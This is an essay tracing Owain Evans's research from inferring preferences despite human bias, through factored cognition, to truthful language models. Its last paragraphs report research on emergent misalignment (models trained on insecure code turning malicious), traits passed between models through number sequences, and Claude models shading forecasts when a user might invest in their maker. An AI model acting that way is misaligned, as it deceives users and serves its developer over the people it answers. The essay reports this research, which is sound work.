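A simpler alternative is to keep the assumption of noisy rationality and measure how noisy people are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked people to pursue a reward function the researchers had chosen, and estimated the noise level α from how well they did. The learner then used that estimate to infer other reward functions. Many earlier systems had simply set α to 1.

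Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's rationality is worse than underestimating it. Suppose that someone who values coffee at 3 and tea at 1 picks tea by mistake, and that the learner is comparing this person with a tea lover who has the reverse values. If the learner assumes α = 1, the mistake shifts the odds towards the tea lover by a factor of 7.4. The factor is about 400 at α = 3 and only 1.2 at α = 0.1. A low α therefore limits the damage from any one error.

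In simulations, the fitted noise level beat the default for short-sighted agents and for agents that attend only to the most intense part of an experience, but it did not help with agents that overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The gains suggest that a learner can improve without modeling each bias explicitly. A learner that knew the true bias often did much better, though, as Evans would expect. The learners in this study also saw only five pieces of feedback about each new reward function. In the tea example, ten identical mistakes at α = 0.1 mislead the learner as much as one at α = 1, so a fitted noise level slows the wrong inference but doesn't stop it.

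The study also included seven real users, who guided an agent around a grid with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting α improved the results from their demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The researchers knew the right answers because they had assigned the users' goals. Many of the users' errors may have come from the controls, and such slips are closer to random noise than to temptation or false belief.

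A bias can even help a learner infer someone's preferences, if the learner understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both, regardless of which is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, and a learner that knows about the optimism can infer the preference from that choice.

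### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has continued to look for ways to tell bias from preference. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) aimed to infer from people's actions what they fail to attend to. They combined a cognitive model of attention with deep reinforcement learning and applied the method to driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. This used the kind of explicit bias model that Evans recommended in a much more realistic setting than his small grid of streets. The scenes came from real roads, but the drivers whose attention they estimated were artificial agents, so they had not yet tested the method on people.

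In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who learn by trial and error which of several options gives the most reward. Suppose a slot machine pays out half the time, and a player notices every win but mistakes a fifth of the losses for wins. The player experiences a machine that pays out 60% of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased player at a machine that really does. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the actions cannot tell two such players apart. In their simulations, standard classifiers given up to 800 actions per user were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

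An observer who can intervene may do better. If the observer makes the machine lose every time, an unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who tends to see a loss as a win when expecting one, keeps playing. This intervention separated the two kinds of user within 16 to 27 rounds. It works for confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The proof about passive observation covers a fixed distortion like the slot-machine player's, so whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias remains open. Biechy and colleagues did not test human users, and they said that forcing 16 failures in a row on someone would be far too disruptive in practice.

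Language models are another source of information about bias, because their training text includes a great deal about human error. Developers commonly train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually assume the same noise level for every choice. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and gave suspect choices less weight. They simulated the human feedback from two sets of questions designed to provoke known biases, with three biased choices for every sound one.

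On the larger set, the model trained this way gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained on the same data with a fixed noise level scored about 1.7% at all four levels the researchers tried. As Evans had argued, treating errors as noise does not help when most of the feedback is wrong in the same direction. On the smaller set, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

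The method depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. GPT-5.2 identified the more biased answer in 98.0% of pairs on the smaller set. On the larger set, the researchers used a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, which was right 82.2% of the time after correction with 20 labelled examples per bias. For the 21 biases that Mistral-7B recognised more than 85% of the time, training with its estimates raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with using a fixed noise level. For the four biases where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues overcame the limits of behavioural data by using an outside standard of rationality. They acknowledged that letting a model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

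Predicting how people will behave is harder than spotting a bias in a question written to provoke it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared predictions from models including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that economists got a similar result from a game in which players try to guess a number close to a set fraction of the average guess. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models overestimated how strategically people play. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better.

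Liu and colleagues also compared how models and people interpret other people's decisions, and found that the two sets of inferences were highly correlated. People, like the models, seem to expect others to act rationally. This is a problem for the 2016 experiments, because a learner could agree closely with human judges by sharing their mistakes. But Evans's subjects readily suggested temptation and false belief as explanations, so people may expect less rationality in everyday stories like a walk to lunch.

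## Why Evans moved to language-model research

Evans had stopped publishing on inferring preferences by the time most of these experiments appeared. His last works on the subject, the essay with Steinhardt and an online textbook, date from 2017, and his first papers on language models date from 2021. He does not seem to have said publicly why he changed direction, so his motives must be inferred from his publications, grants and interviews.

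### The first grant

Before he worked on AI safety, Evans was interested in how people infer one another's goals. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) includes papers on inferring goals and preferences that date from 2009 and 2010, when he was a doctoral student in philosophy at MIT. From 2015 to 2018, he and Stuhlmüller held a grant of $227,212 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

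The project's main aim, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Inferring Human Values*, was to develop algorithms that learn people's preferences despite their mistakes and impulses. Evans and Stuhlmüller also planned to test the algorithms on real-world data, compare the results with people's own judgments about their preferences, and ask whether the approach could teach an AI the whole of human values.

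Evans and his coauthors achieved the main aim on a small scale, for a few biases in invented scenarios. They achieved the comparison only in part, because their subjects judged the preferences of a figure on a map, not their own. Evans's publication list appears to include no test of the method on real-world choices. He did reach an answer to the theoretical question, but it was discouraging. The 2017 essay argued that standard IRL would miss some of a person's values even with unlimited data.

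The grant also produced agentmodels.org, an interactive textbook that Evans began in spring 2016 and published the next year with Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. It teaches readers to program agents like the naive and sophisticated walkers from first principles, and comes with an open-source code library. According to Kumar, Evans and his coauthors wanted to explain in full a method that their short conference papers could only sketch. They also hoped to attract people with mathematical and programming talent to AI safety, as similar teaching material had done before.

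By September 2016, Evans was looking beyond everyday choices for evidence of people's preferences. One of the new projects that Kumar describes aimed to predict what a person would conclude after long deliberation, using signals that were easier to collect. A considered judgment is less likely to reflect a passing temptation, so a learner has less bias to allow for. This project appears to have led to a 2018 technical report on predicting deliberative judgments. Another project examined how occasional human feedback could keep a reinforcement learning agent from taking catastrophic or irreversible actions.

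### Evans's verdict in 2018

Davey interviewed Evans for the Future of Life Institute in October 2018. In Davey's paraphrase, Evans thought the central problem, telling which actions express someone's values and which result from bias, was "difficult or even impossible in general". Davey thought IRL could still make progress with predictable patterns such as time inconsistency, but many biases are less clear.

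In Evans's example, a person promises to clean the house and then goes to a party instead. The 2016 model could describe this person as a naive hyperbolic discounter, but the invitation was also new information. Someone with perfectly consistent preferences might change their plans after hearing about a party they would enjoy more.

Even if the learner could establish that the person was a hyperbolic discounter, it would still have to favor either the person's promise to clean or their wish to go out. Evans's model settled this in advance by treating the undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences. A machine that followed the model might remind the person about the cleaning, while one that treated living for the moment as a value might book a taxi to the party.

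Evans told Davey that this was a problem for "using only inverse reinforcement learning", which leaves open combining it with other evidence. He said that he and Stuhlmüller had shown the problem more precisely than anyone before, and that one of their results was "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why it's difficult".

### Breaking reasoning into small steps

In the same interview, Evans said that he wanted AI systems to recognise people's biased decisions and "help us better pursue our long-term preferences". Such a system would sometimes give advice that looked wrong. Davey imagines an anxious driver on the way to a first date who rejects a slightly longer but less stressful route. To trust a machine that disagrees with them, people need a way to check its reasoning.

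Evans and Stuhlmüller had begun working on amplification, a method of Christiano's. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to an AI system and combining the answers. Developers then train a new version of the system to produce such answers by itself, and the person uses this version to tackle harder questions. This works only if people can divide sophisticated reasoning into small, mostly independent steps, an idea known as factored cognition. Evans told Davey that it was unclear how generally this was possible, because people often rely on intuitions that are hard to break down.

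Evans came closest to explaining why he left IRL in the description of his next grant, $225,000 from the Future of Life Institute for *Factored Cognition*. The description calls existing approaches, including IRL, "arguably not safely scalable", because a system may stop being aligned with human interests once its cognitive resources exceed those of its human overseer. In amplification, the overseer can use the previous version of the system, which is meant to keep the overseer ahead of the version being trained.

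Unlike the objection about bias, this one would apply even if people were perfectly rational, since a rational person could still fail to understand a much more capable machine. It was also made to a funder to argue for amplification as the alternative, rather than for research on language models.

Evans and Stuhlmüller could not yet test the idea directly. Their project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients* (2018) proposed using "humans as stand-ins for AI", with people doing the small reasoning tasks that they hoped machines would do later. Much of this work took place at Ought, a nonprofit that Stuhlmüller had founded to develop machine learning for deliberation, according to its funder Open Philanthropy. In May 2018, Ought named Christiano and Evans, who were both on its board, as contributors to its factored cognition project. Evans became a research scientist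 there in 2019. He helped with experiments in which people evaluated arguments one step at a time and solved maths problems in relay teams.

### Truthful language models

Evans's 2020 CV lists research on amplification, neural networks and art, and the spread of Covid-19, but no papers on language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Lin and colleagues found that many of the false answers "mimic popular misconceptions" and that larger models generally did worse.

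A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, which helps to explain why a model that predicts text better can give more false answers. Suppose 70% of the passages answering a certain question repeat a myth. A model that reproduces this distribution perfectly will repeat the myth 70% of the time, whereas a weaker model may give an answer too vague to be false. Lin and colleagues counted non-committal answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful.

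A language model that imitates people will pick up their false beliefs along with their knowledge. This resembles the problem Evans had studied in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner that overlooks someone's false belief about a café will infer the wrong preferences from their walk there.

The resemblance is limited, however, because researchers can check most factual answers against evidence other than human behaviour. In a forum comment collected in *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, Evans notes that TruthfulQA came with 6,600 reference answers, both true and false, and citations for the true ones. Nobody could supply a similar answer key for whether the partygoer really preferred to clean the house. TruthfulQA therefore avoids the non-identifiability that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved for preferences, at least for judging a model's answers.

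A model's beliefs are harder to determine. In *Truthful and honest AI*, an undated call for research that cites work up to 2021, Evans distinguishes a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts only what it believes. An honest system that believed the Earth was flat would say it was flat. He asks whether GPT-3 "knows" an answer if it can predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson no. Accurate predictions are not enough to establish what the model knows, just as they are not enough to establish a person's preferences.

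This work is more clearly linked to the 2018 grant. Evans argued in the call for research that advanced AI systems may act in ways too complex for people to evaluate, so that ordinary human feedback cannot provide a good reward signal. If a system honestly reported the consequences of its actions, developers could use its reports in training. Amplification was meant to solve the same problem by giving the overseer more help.

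Evans also saw benefits outside alignment. He set out the wider case in *Truthful AI* (2021), written with Cotton-Barratt and other colleagues at Oxford and OpenAI. *Truthful AI* discusses how to develop and govern AI that does not lie. In the abstract for *Truthful language models and AI alignment*, a 2023 talk for the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, he argued that language models would play an increasingly central role in how people learn about the world. That is a reason to study truthful models, but it does not explain why he had given up inferring preferences.

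### Which explanation fits the dates?

Evans plausibly left IRL because it is hard to separate biases from values. He described this problem in the 2017 essay and again in the 2018 interview, just before discussing amplification. But he had started other projects by 2016, before Armstrong and Mindermann published their theorem, and Shah's experiments came too late to have prompted the change. Evans still listed "learning human preferences" among his research topics in 2020. He seems more likely to have gradually searched for better ways to align AI than to have suddenly lost faith in one method.

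His interest in human reasoning is the best documented, since it accounts for a grant, a job and several publications between 2018 and 2020. It may also have led him to language models, which could do the small reasoning tasks that people had done in Ought's experiments. William Saunders, the first author of Ought's study of step-by-step arguments, also co-wrote *Truthful AI*. But Evans's first language-model papers were about truthfulness, not about whether models could divide up a problem.

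The arrival of capable language models best explains when Evans moved to studying them. In an August 2024 podcast, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he said he had been "playing around a lot" with them since 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. In an undated forum exchange about maths word problems, he called GPT-3's performance "an amazing level of robustness relative to 2018 deep learning systems". But he had turned away from IRL at least two years before GPT-3 appeared, so its arrival cannot explain that decision.

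Language models also suited the way Evans liked to work. He said on the podcast that he looks for topics that need both conceptual work and experiments, and that researchers could cheaply train and test leading models through OpenAI's online service. He said that studying a model was in a way like studying its cognition, so he could draw on his training in philosophy and cognitive science. When the interviewer asked whether that background had led to his style of research, Evans said it was "hard to know the causality".

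Evans's move to language models also shifted his focus away from preference learning. He said in 2024 that training language models on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was important but that he had not worked on it recently. By then he had begun leading Truthful AI, a new research group in Berkeley that he describes on his website as a nonprofit.

His current research is mostly about how language models acquire unwanted traits. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he described how training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and how a model can pass on a liking for owls to another model through sequences of numbers. He and his colleagues have also found that Claude models give a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting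 when a user is thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes them.
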